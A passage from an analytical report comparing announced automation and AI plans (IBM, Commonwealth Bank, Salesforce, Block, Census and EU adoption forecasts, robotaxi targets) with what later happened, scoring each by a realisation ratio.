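The prediction counted posts, including those IBM would leave empty when people left. The five years end in May 2028, so it is too early to judge the prediction, but the start was slow. In May 2025 Krishna told the Wall Street Journal that AI agents had replaced a couple of hundred human resources workers, and Particle.news' *Report Tallies 55,000 U.S. Job Cuts Attributed to AI in 2025* later gave the number as several hundred. If that means 500, IBM had reached 6% of the predicted total halfway through the period. IBM may have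 left other back-office posts empty without announcing it, which would raise that share.

Krishna also said in 2025 that IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople. But its annual reports seem inconsistent with this, showing about 282,000 employees at the end of 2023 and 270,000 a year later. In early 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that IBM would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, after rewriting the jobs so that juniors spent less time on tasks AI could do.

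By then a different story was circulating online, in which IBM had fired 8,000 people, discovered that AI couldn't do their jobs, and hired as many back. It seems to have grown out of the 7,800 figure. Somebody turned a forecast about unfilled posts into layoffs that had already happened, and treated the hiring of programmers as an admission that AI couldn't do the work.

### Forty-five jobs at the Commonwealth Bank

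In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced its calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, and let the staff keep them, so the realisation ratio is 0 out of 45.

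Even the bank's own number didn't justify the cut. An Australian full-time week is 38 hours, so 45 people work 1,710 hours. For 2,000 calls to fill that time, each call would have to last:

1,710 × 60 / 2,000 = 51 minutes

If calls took a more ordinary ten minutes each, the bot saved the work of about nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, but apparently nobody with the power to stop the cut did this check, which takes a minute.

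The case is well known because a union could take it to a tribunal. A company whose staff have no union can make the same mistake, ask the remaining staff to work overtime, and quietly advertise the jobs again six months later, so public reversals are probably a small share of all reversals.

### Salesforce's support staff

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in a podcast interview released around the start of September 2025 that he had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. This 44% cut in one department is a much bigger change than the other two.

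Particle.news reported that AI was handling up to half of the work at Salesforce. If that means half of the conversations, Salesforce's cut of 4,000 support jobs looks too large compared with Klarna's figures, since the two-thirds of chats that AI handled at Klarna made up 23% of its agents' work. Salesforce may have measured work rather than conversations, its AI may have taken harder cases, or it may have needed fewer support staff for other reasons. The company said it had moved hundreds of support staff into jobs such as sales and consulting, so fewer than 4,000 people left.

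Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so Benioff's claim that they had allowed the company to cut its support staff almost in half also advertised its product. The claim may still be true, but Salesforce had more reason than most companies to credit AI.

### Two large cases from 2026

The most drastic cut came in February 2026 at Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App. Jack Dorsey, who runs it, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 because, he said, AI tools had changed what a company needs. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

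Block had more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023, so it would still have more people after the cut than before the pandemic. Quite possibly, Block had too many employees and AI made it easier to manage without them. The forecast about other companies runs until February 2027 and looks wrong so far, since American employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier.

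In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. These employees make and ship the company's products, so the plan concerns factory and warehouse work, although many reports listed it among the AI layoffs. The forecast can be checked because it gives a percentage and a date, but checking it in 2030 will require a record of the workforce's current size.

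### The American totals

The usual source for figures on layoffs blamed on AI is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that companies in the United States announce each month and sorts them by the reason each company gives.

| | 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts that employers attributed to AI | 54,836 | 142,393 |
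| All announced cuts | about 1.2 million | 692,510 |
| AI's share | under 5% | 21% |

The 2025 figure for AI comes from *Challenger Report December 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026), and the 2026 figure comes from *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the total for 2026.

AI's share rose so sharply partly because other cuts fell by half. In 2025 the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government accounted for almost 294,000 cuts, and most of that didn't happen again. If cuts for other reasons had stayed at the 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 11%, still more than double its 2025 share.

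The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI varied widely by month, from 142 in December 2025 to 38,579 in May 2026, when AI was the most common reason given, according to CME Group (2026). Technology doesn't spread that erratically, and the swings occur because a few large companies make announcements in some months and not in others.

The job-cut figures for November 2026, for example, include a Procter & Gamble plan that runs until 2030. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts that month, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble is a consumer products company based in Ohio, so its plan probably makes up a large part of both numbers. Puri's *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*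 (2026) puts the plan at 7,000 jobs, which would be a third of the month's AI total. If Challenger counted closer to 15,000 jobs, the share would be about 70%.

These are announced cuts, and someone would have to check the payrolls to find out how often such cuts are carried out. They are also small, since American employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month and the AI cuts of 2026 come to less than 1% of the total. *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), published the same week as Challenger's November count, noted that new claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969.

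### An empty box in New York

Companies planning a mass layoff in New York State have to file a notice. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and companies that tick it have to name the technology. After more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

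It's hard to believe that this is the whole truth. Suppose that AI had contributed to layoffs at 5% of those companies and that all of them answered honestly. The chance of finding no ticked boxes would be:

0.95^160 = about 0.03%

If the true share were 1%, the chance of the box being empty would be about 20%. The empty box is therefore believable if a few very large employers account for nearly all the AI layoffs, which seems at least partly true given how much the Challenger numbers fluctuate. Otherwise, some companies are leaving the box blank when they should tick it.

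Employers have an excuse for not reporting automation, because the state added the question without changing the law behind it. They may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company's lawyers will also see little to gain from volunteering the information.

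### What managers say when somebody asks them

Surveys of managers are the main evidence on how many AI layoffs companies come to regret, and nearly all the surveys come from firms with something to sell. The best-known is from Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software and so benefits if managers think they plan layoffs badly. In its 2025 survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, 39% said they had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said they had made the wrong decisions about it. Many articles reported this as "more than half of companies regret replacing workers with AI", but those who said so were about 21% of all the leaders surveyed. Managers can also regret picking the wrong people or cutting too early without hiring anybody back.

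Gartner, which sells research and advice to the managers it surveys, asked 321 heads of customer service in October 2025 whether AI had led them to reduce their staff, and only 20% said yes. Customer service is where AI ought to be strongest, and it is where Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce all made their cuts. Gartner later predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire people to do similar work.

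Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported on a survey of about 1,000 executives in Harvard Business Review in January 2026. Many had cut staff or slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI that was already working. Srinivasan runs an institute that studies the returns companies get from AI, so he has a stake in the subject too, but the result fits the cases in this section. The Commonwealth Bank cut jobs because of a bot that had barely started, and Krishna was talking about the next five years.

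### Too much credit and too little

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in a layoff and reasons to hide it, and the same company can do both.

Companies' reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts mostly concern investors. Admitting to over-hiring in 2021 or losing customers is embarrassing, while saying that AI has made the company more efficient may raise the share price. In a survey of American hiring managers by Resume.org, which sells help with writing CVs, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was better received than money trouble. The tech industry's cuts in 2025 followed years of over-hiring, according to an analysis by Challenger reported in Fortune, and nobody has a good way to divide them between the two causes. Jassy was unusual in saying that Amazon's first round of cuts wasn't really about AI.

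But a company that says AI has replaced workers may face a strike, a tribunal case or angry customers. Companies have no investors to impress in a state filing, so the reasons to keep quiet outweigh the reasons to mention AI. This probably explains much of the gap between New York's forms and the Challenger count, since companies choose what to tell the press and what to tell the labour department.

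Much of AI's effect on jobs occurs without layoffs. Klarna shrank by more than 1,500 people in two years, mainly by not replacing those who left, and those departures would not appear in a count of layoffs or on New York's layoff notice form. IBM's planned reduction of 7,800 jobs was also to come partly from leaving posts unfilled. The people who lose out are those who would have been hired, and they don't know they were affected, so economists look for the effect in employment figures for young workers.

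Challenger's count of 142,393 could be higher than the number of layoffs AI caused and far lower than the number of jobs it removed.

### How to tell which is happening

A fall in headcount can't show whether AI took over the work, because several things can cause the same fall. Suppose a support centre has 500 staff and handles 100,000 cases a month, or 200 per person. A year after it installs an AI agent, it has 350 staff, and management attributes the reduction to AI.

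| What happened | All cases | Cases AI finished | Cases others took | Cases per remaining employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over the work | 100,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Customers left | 70,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| The company moved work to a contractor | 100,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 200 |
| The remaining staff work harder | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 286 |

AI replaced workers only in the top row, but all four rows look the same on the payroll. The company has every number in the table and could publish them in a paragraph. Failing to do so would be a reason to doubt its claim. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast similarly want employers that blame AI to name the work it changes.

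The count of cases that AI finished has to leave out customers who gave up or came back the next day with the same question, because a support system can close many chats by frustrating customers. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries was useful evidence for this reason.

If a company cuts jobs before its AI is in regular use, the AI can't have done the work yet, and the company is predicting that it will. Job advertisements over the next year show whether the prediction was right, especially ones for the same work in a cheaper country or through an agency. If a competitor without the AI has cut just as many people, weak demand is the more likely cause.

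Several states are trying to collect better information about layoffs caused by AI. California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that will require employers to disclose in layoff notices when AI or other automation caused the cuts, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027. A similar Connecticut law has applied since October 2026. Both laws should identify some employers that would leave New York's box blank, but they cover only layoffs, so a company that shrinks as Klarna did will have nothing to report.

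New York's legislature has passed a bill that would go further, requiring companies with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people they displaced because of AI, how many jobs they created, and how many posts they chose not to refill, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. Employers would be reporting on themselves, and the biases would remain. But a company would have to explain the difference if it told its shareholders that AI had replaced 4,000 people and told the state that it had replaced none.

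## Firms' stated plans to use AI and what later surveys found

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to be using it within six months. The second answer is a forecast, and the Bureau's later surveys provide a check on it. A company may explain its layoffs differently to shareholders and to a state labour department, but firms have much less reason to tailor their answers to this survey because the Bureau publishes only totals.

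The sample is about 1.2 million employers of every size. The Bureau divides them into six groups and contacts one group every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions every 12 weeks. Only 10% to 16% reply, but a full round still produces more than 100,000 answers.

### What firms expected and what they did

| When the Bureau asked | Using AI | Expecting to use it within six months | Using it about six months later | Realisation ratio |
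|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 65% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% | about 25% |
| End of 2024 | 6.3% | 9.2% | about 9% | about 93% |
| Late summer 2025 | 9.7% | 13.7% | Not comparable | Probably 25%–45% |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | about 21.3% | 20.6% | about 83% |
| April 2026 | 19.8% | at most 23% | 24.6% | at least 150% |

The early figures come from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), and those for the next two rows from ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. The 5.7% is calculated from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. It gives the rise in the adoption rate over the year to September 2025 as 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, so the starting rate was 3.9 / 0.68 = 5.7%. For the newest rows, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least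 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the range of expectations, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every result since November 2025.

Firms overestimated their future AI use in 2023 and early 2024, were about right at the end of 2024, and underestimated it in the spring of 2026. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the survey's predictions with its later results. They found a similar "learning curve", in which use grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and then at about the expected rate. Their data end with the second quarter of 2026. Use then rose from 21.7% at the end of June to 24.6% in early October, faster than firms had forecast.

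The ratios in the early rows are sensitive to survey error, because the planned increases were very small and the fortnightly results vary. In the summer of 2025, for example, two consecutive surveys gave 8.8% and 9.7%. If the true rate in February 2024 had been 5.0% instead of 5.4%, the ratio in that row would be 44%.

Excluding the row that isn't comparable, firms' forecasts missed by only about 0.9 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.6. They beat "no change" much more clearly than the robot industry's forecasts did, though firms were predicting only their own behaviour, six months ahead. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, Highfill and Samuels found an average error of under 2 points, with large differences between industries. TechInformed reported that finance firms and professional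 services firms, such as law firms and consultancies, were still expecting too little growth at the end of 2025.

A forecast of the total can be accurate even when many individual firms' forecasts are wrong. In the survey's first months, 2.8% of firms didn't use AI but planned to start, and about one in seven of those already using it expected to stop. Another 22.9% of all firms didn't know whether they would be using it. The Bureau counts a "don't know" as neither yes nor no, so these firms add nothing to the expected rate. If a tenth of them had adopted AI, that alone would have added 2.3 points to the share of firms using it, almost twice the rise that firms forecast in February 2024.

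Highfill and Samuels compared national and industry totals, which don't show whether the firms that said they would use AI within six months were the ones that adopted it. Researchers with access to individual replies could check this because each firm receives the survey four or five times a year.

### When the question changes

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed this to "in any of its business functions", and the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17.3%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the increase came from the new wording, not from a surge in use.

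This ruins the comparison for the forecast that firms made in late summer 2025. The rate six months later was about 18.5%, which gives a ratio of 220%:

(18.5 − 9.7) / (13.7 − 9.7) = 220%

Almost all of that comes from the new wording. A rough correction assumes that the new question gives answers 1.73 times as high as the old one (17.3 / 10). The 18.5% then becomes 10.7% on the old basis, and the ratio falls to 25%. But this attributes the whole jump to wording, and some firms must have adopted AI between the last old survey in September and the first new one in November. If use kept growing at the previous year's pace in those weeks, the ratio is about 43%. Under either estimate, firms had probably expected more AI adoption than occurred, although the raw figures don't show this.

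The November 2025 forecast is the first made entirely on the new basis. Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, calculated that firms expected AI use to rise by about 4 percentage points in six months. The actual rise was 3.3 points.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question's wording again because a presidential order had renamed AI in government documents. It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first two surveys with the new wording, 24.2% and 25.0% of businesses reported using AI, compared with 24.6% just before. The new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents, although two surveys are limited evidence.

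The chart that Willison was updating shows how a short series can mislead. In the summer of 2025, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees appeared to fall from nearly 14% to 12%, and commentators took this as a sign that big companies were losing interest. One finance professor said that trillions in AI investment should probably be reconsidered. With the new wording, reported use among firms of this size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

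### The World Economic Forum's machines

The best-known forecasts of how much work machines will do come from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that runs the Davos meetings. Every two or three years it surveys large employers for its *Future of Jobs* report, mostly through their heads of personnel or strategy. Until 2023 it asked them what share of work machines currently did and what share they expected machines to do in a few years.

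| Report | Done by machines at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

Employers answered the survey for the 2023 report around the turn of that year, almost exactly when the first forecast came due. The realisation ratio is:

(34 − 29) / (42 − 29) = 38%

By then, about half of the second forecast's period had passed, but the automated share had risen by only 1 of the predicted 14 percentage points. The Forum's new report noted the discrepancy, and the employers surveyed for it lowered the forecast to 42% by 2027, the figure that the 2018 report had given for 2022.

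It is impossible to tell whether the 2027 forecast is on course, because the 2025 report counted tasks shared by people and machines separately. Employers said that people alone did 47% of tasks, machines alone 22%, and the two together 30%. The machine share is therefore 22% if shared tasks are excluded and about half if they are included.

Another reason for caution about the ratios is that no company records the share of tasks that machines do. The figures are impressions, so a move from 33% to 34% could easily be noise. The Forum also surveys a different set of companies each time. The 313 companies in the 2018 report employed more than 15 million people, about 48,000 each, and the 803 in the 2023 report employed 11.3 million, about 14,000 each. If the first group was more automated because its companies were larger, the true rise was bigger than the 5 points shown. But in each report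 the same respondents gave both the starting level and the forecast. Respondents in both 2018 and 2020 expected automation to speed up sharply, yet it kept rising by about a point a year.

### Why large employers give different answers

Most American firms are much smaller than those the Forum surveys. About 57% have fewer than five employees, and only 0.9% have 250 or more, though that 0.9% employs over half the workforce.

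Large firms would report more AI use even if their workers were no keener on it. Suppose every worker in the country has a 1% chance of using AI for the job. The chance that a firm has at least one user is then:

- with 5 employees, 1 − 0.99^5 = 5%
- with 250 employees, 1 − 0.99^250 = 92%

A panel of large employers will therefore report that nearly everybody has adopted AI while the average worker has hardly touched it. (Census respondents apparently set the bar higher than one user, or the rate for firms of 250 or more would be far above 40%.)

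Allen compares three surveys from late 2025 that gave widely different rates of AI use. The Census Bureau's rate, which counts every firm equally, was 18%. A household survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives, gave 78%, weighted by employment. More than a quarter of the firms in that survey had at least 250 employees. Allen thinks the gap is probably due mainly to differences in whom the surveys sample and count, but adds that senior executives may now feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure, which could raise their figure.

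The same problem affects figures that don't come from surveys. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that "more than half of all businesses" paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure, 55.9%, covers customers of Ramp, a company that sells payment cards and expense software. The Census Bureau's rate that month was 23.8%. The consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey found that nearly nine in ten organisations used AI, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of the survey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

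None of these numbers is wrong. A forecast from a panel of big employers may be a fair guide to what big employers will do, and those employers matter a great deal for jobs. But it is misleading to apply the percentage to companies in general, or to calculate growth from one survey's current rate to another survey's forecast.

### Europe's 75%

The European Union's Digital Decade programme aims for 75% of EU enterprises to be using AI, cloud computing or big-data analytics by 2030. This is a policy target rather than the firms' own forecast. Measured progress towards it depends heavily on whether using any one of the three technologies is enough for a firm to count.

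Read literally, a firm that does any one of the three counts, and about 55% already did in 2023. The EU would need another 20 points in seven years, less than 3 a year, and could get there largely through firms that rent online storage. But the European Commission also measures each technology separately against the 75%, and for AI that is a very different task. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least 10 employees every year. It found that 8% of them used AI in 2021, still 8% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Four years into a nine-year plan, the realisation ratio was:

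(20 − 8) / (75 − 8) = 18%

Going from 20% to 75% in five years requires growth of:

(75 / 20)^(1/5) − 1 = 30% a year

To reach its target, the EU needs the share of firms using AI to rise by 11 percentage points a year. That looks hard, because the largest annual rise so far is 6.5 points. The target looks easier to reach when judged by growth in the number of firms using AI, which was 69% in 2024 and 48% in 2025.

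The ratio of users to non-users is a better measure than either way of counting for a technology that spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer firms are left to adopt it. The ratio is 0.25 when 20% of firms use AI and 3 when 75% do, so it has to grow twelvefold in five years, or by a factor of 1.64 each year. In 2025 it grew by a factor of 1.60. At that rate, 72% of firms would be using AI in 2030, just short of the target.

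The target is possible if five years in a row go as well as 2025, but 2025 was already slower on this measure than 2024. Earlier office technology gives less reason for optimism. Goldschlag points out that the share of employed American adults who used a computer at work took 13 years to rise from 24.6% to 49.8%.

The Commission's experts have forecast too little adoption as well as too much. In July 2024 the Commission projected that on current trends only 17% of EU firms would be using AI by 2030, but the share passed 17% the following year. The projection relied on data from a period when the share had barely changed, just as the robot forecasts made after a boom assumed that the boom would continue.

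### What firms expected AI to do to their staff

Firms' plans to use AI have come true more reliably than their expectations about its effects. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked firms that used AI a set of extra questions, and about 5% said AI had increased or reduced their total employment. Census researchers reported in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2024) that firms using AI expected this share to rise to 12% within six months.

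When the Bureau asked again two years later, 2.3% of AI users said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The share reporting a change fell from 5.4% to 4.3% instead of rising to 12%, so the realisation ratio is below zero.

The figure makes the forecasts look somewhat worse than they were, because the two groups of firms differed. More than three times as many firms were using AI by the second survey, partly because the question was broader, and many of the added firms used it only lightly. The share of all firms reporting any effect on jobs rose from about 0.3% to 0.8%. Even so, firms that were already using AI, and could see its effects firsthand, greatly overestimated how soon it would change their staffing.

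Highfill and Samuels found a similar gap over a longer period. They compared the reasons firms gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018, before chatbots could write usable text, with what later happened in those firms' industries. They found no statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output in industries where firms had said they wanted to automate labour. The data cover whole industries, so averaging could have hidden a real effect at a few firms.

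In the largest recent survey of expectations, central banks and university economists put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About nine in ten saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). For the next three years, the executives forecast, on average, 1.4% higher productivity, 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer jobs.

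A cut of 0.7% over three years is seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 employees. That is far smaller than the 30% of back-office jobs that IBM's chief executive talked about, or the 44% of support jobs that Salesforce said it had cut. The average and the announcements can both be right, since an average across thousands of firms can include a few with very large cuts. But the public announcements alone give a distorted picture of what managers in general expect.

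Employees who answered a similar question expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The two forecasts can't both be right about the same firms, but even after three years it will be hard to tell which was right, because many things can change a firm's headcount by more than the 0.7% cut that executives forecast. The economists will probably have to ask the executives again and trust them to separate AI's effect from other causes.

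The executives had reason to be cautious about timing. More than two-thirds of them regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### One chatbot licence counts as adoption

A firm can answer "yes" to the Census question while using AI very lightly, and this was common in the second set of extra questions, from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms using AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business to use it. About 15% had trained staff, another 15% had set up new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anybody with AI skills.

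The Bureau also listed 15 business functions, from marketing to research. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer of these functions. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped workers with tasks, without replacing old tasks or creating new ones.

Roughly a tenth of the firms using AI said that it had taken over tasks from employees, and 7.1% of those said that it had taken over a large number. As a share of all American firms, that is:

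20% × 10% × 7.1% = 0.14%

About one firm in 700 was using AI to take over a lot of its workers' tasks, at a time when almost one in five was "using AI". The share is growing. Two years earlier, far fewer firms had handed tasks to AI, and only 2.4% of them reported handing over a lot. Job cuts also seem to depend on how deeply firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or invested more in reorganising around it. After controlling for both, it found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks.

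Worker surveys show the same drop from any use to heavy use. In the household survey that Allen cites, 41% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs by November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Gallup put daily users at 8% of workers in mid-2025, and its latest figure, from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, is 16% for the third quarter of 2026. Daily use has doubled but is still far below headline adoption rates. A study of the euro area also found AI widely used but deep integration "limited and uneven", according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

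There is much less data on AI agents. The Census question mentions "virtual agents", but the term covers things like customer service chatbots, so a yes doesn't show that a firm uses software that carries out a long task by itself. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, which is biased towards large organisations, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting. No more than 10% reported expanding use in any single function, such as IT or marketing. These figures are a year old, and agents are changing quickly.

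How closely people check the work is another clue, because an agent that someone has to supervise at every step saves less labour. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 84% of British businesses using AI reported at least some human input into its results or checking of them. 67% described this involvement as significant, and 2% reported none.

Firms that are still experimenting with AI make the most ambitious plans. The consultancy Deloitte, which sells help with AI projects, asked health care and life sciences companies how many of their AI experiments had gone into regular use. The share was at least 40% at 28% of the companies, and about twice as many (57%) expected to reach that level within three to six months. Firms in the Census survey have forecast growth of more than half in AI use only once, in September 2023, when they expected it to rise from 3.7% to 6.3%. The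 actual increase was about two-thirds of the forecast.

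## What the accurate and inaccurate announcements have in common

Amazon, Pony.ai, Waymo and the Chinese government each met at least one automation target, while most other companies and governments fell far short of theirs. The table below lists 22 plans, best first. It leaves out plans that are still open, such as IBM's for 7,800 jobs. It also leaves out Klarna's announcement about 700 agents, which described work its assistant had already taken over.

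| Who | What | By | Realisation ratio | Slippage | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Five more US cities | 2026 | 200% | None | Not measured |
| Amazon | 10,000 warehouse robots | 2014 | 156% | None | Staff rose tenfold by 2021 |
| China | Double robot density | 2025 | 147% | None | Not measured |
| China | Density of 150 | 2020 | 130% | None | Not measured |
| Pony.ai | 1,000 driverless taxis | 2025 | 123% | None | Not measured |
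| South Korea | 700,000 factory robots | 2023 | 20%–41% | Almost three years so far | Not measured |
| China | 100,000 own-brand robots a year | 2020 | 30% | Two or three years | Not measured |
| Baidu | Taxis in 65 cities | 2025 | 28% | Almost a year so far | Not measured |
| Japan | Double the factory robot market | 2020 | 17%–33% | Probably about six years | Not measured |
| Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars | About 2022 | Under 5% | Almost four years so far | Not measured |
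| Japan | Care robot market of 50 billion yen | 2020 | About 4% | Not known | Homes with robots had slightly more staff |
| Foxconn | 1 million robots | 2014 | 2%–3% | Almost 12 years so far | Staff fell, partly for other reasons |
| Tesla | Driverless rides for half the US population | 2025 | Under 2% | Almost a year so far | None |
| Tesla | Several thousand useful Optimus robots | 2025 | About 0% | Almost a year so far | None |
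| Commonwealth Bank | Voice bot in place of 45 staff | 2025 | 0% | Withdrawn | None, staff kept their jobs |
| Aurora | Driverless freight | 2023 | 0% | 16 months | None |
| Britain | Driverless cars on the roads | 2021 | 0% | Over four years | None |
| Ford | High-volume driverless car | 2021 | 0% | Never reached | None |
| Tesla | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | 0% | Almost six years so far | None |
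| GM | Driverless taxis at scale | 2019 | 0% | Never reached | None |
| Amazon | Regular drone deliveries | 2018 | 0% | Four years | None |
| GM | 14,000 robots | 1990 | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The median realisation ratio is under 5%, and the middle half of the plans range from 0% to about 30%. GM's score for 1990 is missing, but the median would be under 5% whatever GM achieved. Five of the other 21 plans met their target.

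These plans mostly either worked or came to very little, and none scored between 41% and 123%. The mean, about 42%, falls in that gap, so anyone who expects the next plan to be "about 40% true" will probably be wrong.

Ten of the 21 scores concern driverless vehicles, and without them the median rises to about 25%. The scores also depend on definitions, since counting robots of every brand would raise China's score from 30% to 267%.

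### Famous plans can't give a failure rate

These plans are in the table because they were prominent, so the table can't show how often automation plans fail. Newspapers covered Foxconn's plan because a million robots was an astonishing number, and they returned to it because the robots didn't come. A parts maker that tells its local paper it will install 12 robots by spring, and does, gets only one article. This makes announced plans look less accurate than they are. But the record can also leave out failures, because a company can quietly stop mentioning a plan.

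An unbiased sample would have to start with the announcements. A researcher could search one year's annual reports and investor calls from every publicly traded company for statements about robots or AI that give an amount and a date, then freeze the list so that plans that later vanished would stay on it. Years later, somebody else would look up the result of each plan.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2024), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, compared announced plans with deployment in another industry, green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity). They followed the 137 projects announced for 2022 through yearly snapshots of a worldwide project database. Of the capacity that companies in 2021 expected to open in 2022, 2% opened on time, 42% was delayed and 56% disappeared from the database.

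The pandemic and the European energy crisis could explain some of that, but 2023 wasn't much better. The published version of the study, *The Green Hydrogen Ambition and Implementation Gap*, tracked 190 projects and found that 7% of the capacity opened on schedule. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation* put the figure at 4% in the 2025 data. The match with the table's median is partly a coincidence, because green hydrogen costs more than the natural gas it competes with and depends on subsidies that often came late, whereas a factory robot can pay for itself.

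The rate is very different for companies' climate targets. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang found 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and the researchers couldn't find a result for another 320. The failure rate is 12% among companies that reported a result and 39% if all 320 others failed too. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, so a list compiled from press coverage would have missed nearly all of them.

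Missing information also makes it hard to tell how often ordinary deadlines are missed. *Characteristics of On-time and Late Reward Delivery Projects* (2017) examined projects on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays for products in advance. Of the 2,198 projects whose outcome was clear, 54% delivered late. Another 751 gave too little information to judge, so the late share of all 2,949 could be anywhere from 41% to 66%.

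For AI, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) covers 4,892 companies listed in mainland China and labels their AI claims for exaggeration and motive. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) reviews other studies that compare how much a company talks about AI with how many AI job titles appear on its employees' résumés. This work tests whether companies exaggerate what they are doing now, not whether their plans came true. Nobody seems to have taken a fixed list of automation plans and tracked each one to its deadline.

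### What the successful plans shared

In all five successful plans, the machines were already in regular use at the time of the announcement. The same is true of four plans that missed: South Korea's, Baidu's, Japan's plan for factory robots and China's plan for own-brand robots. These four scored between 17% and 41%. The other 12 plans depended on machines that weren't yet routinely doing the job in question, and none reached 5%.

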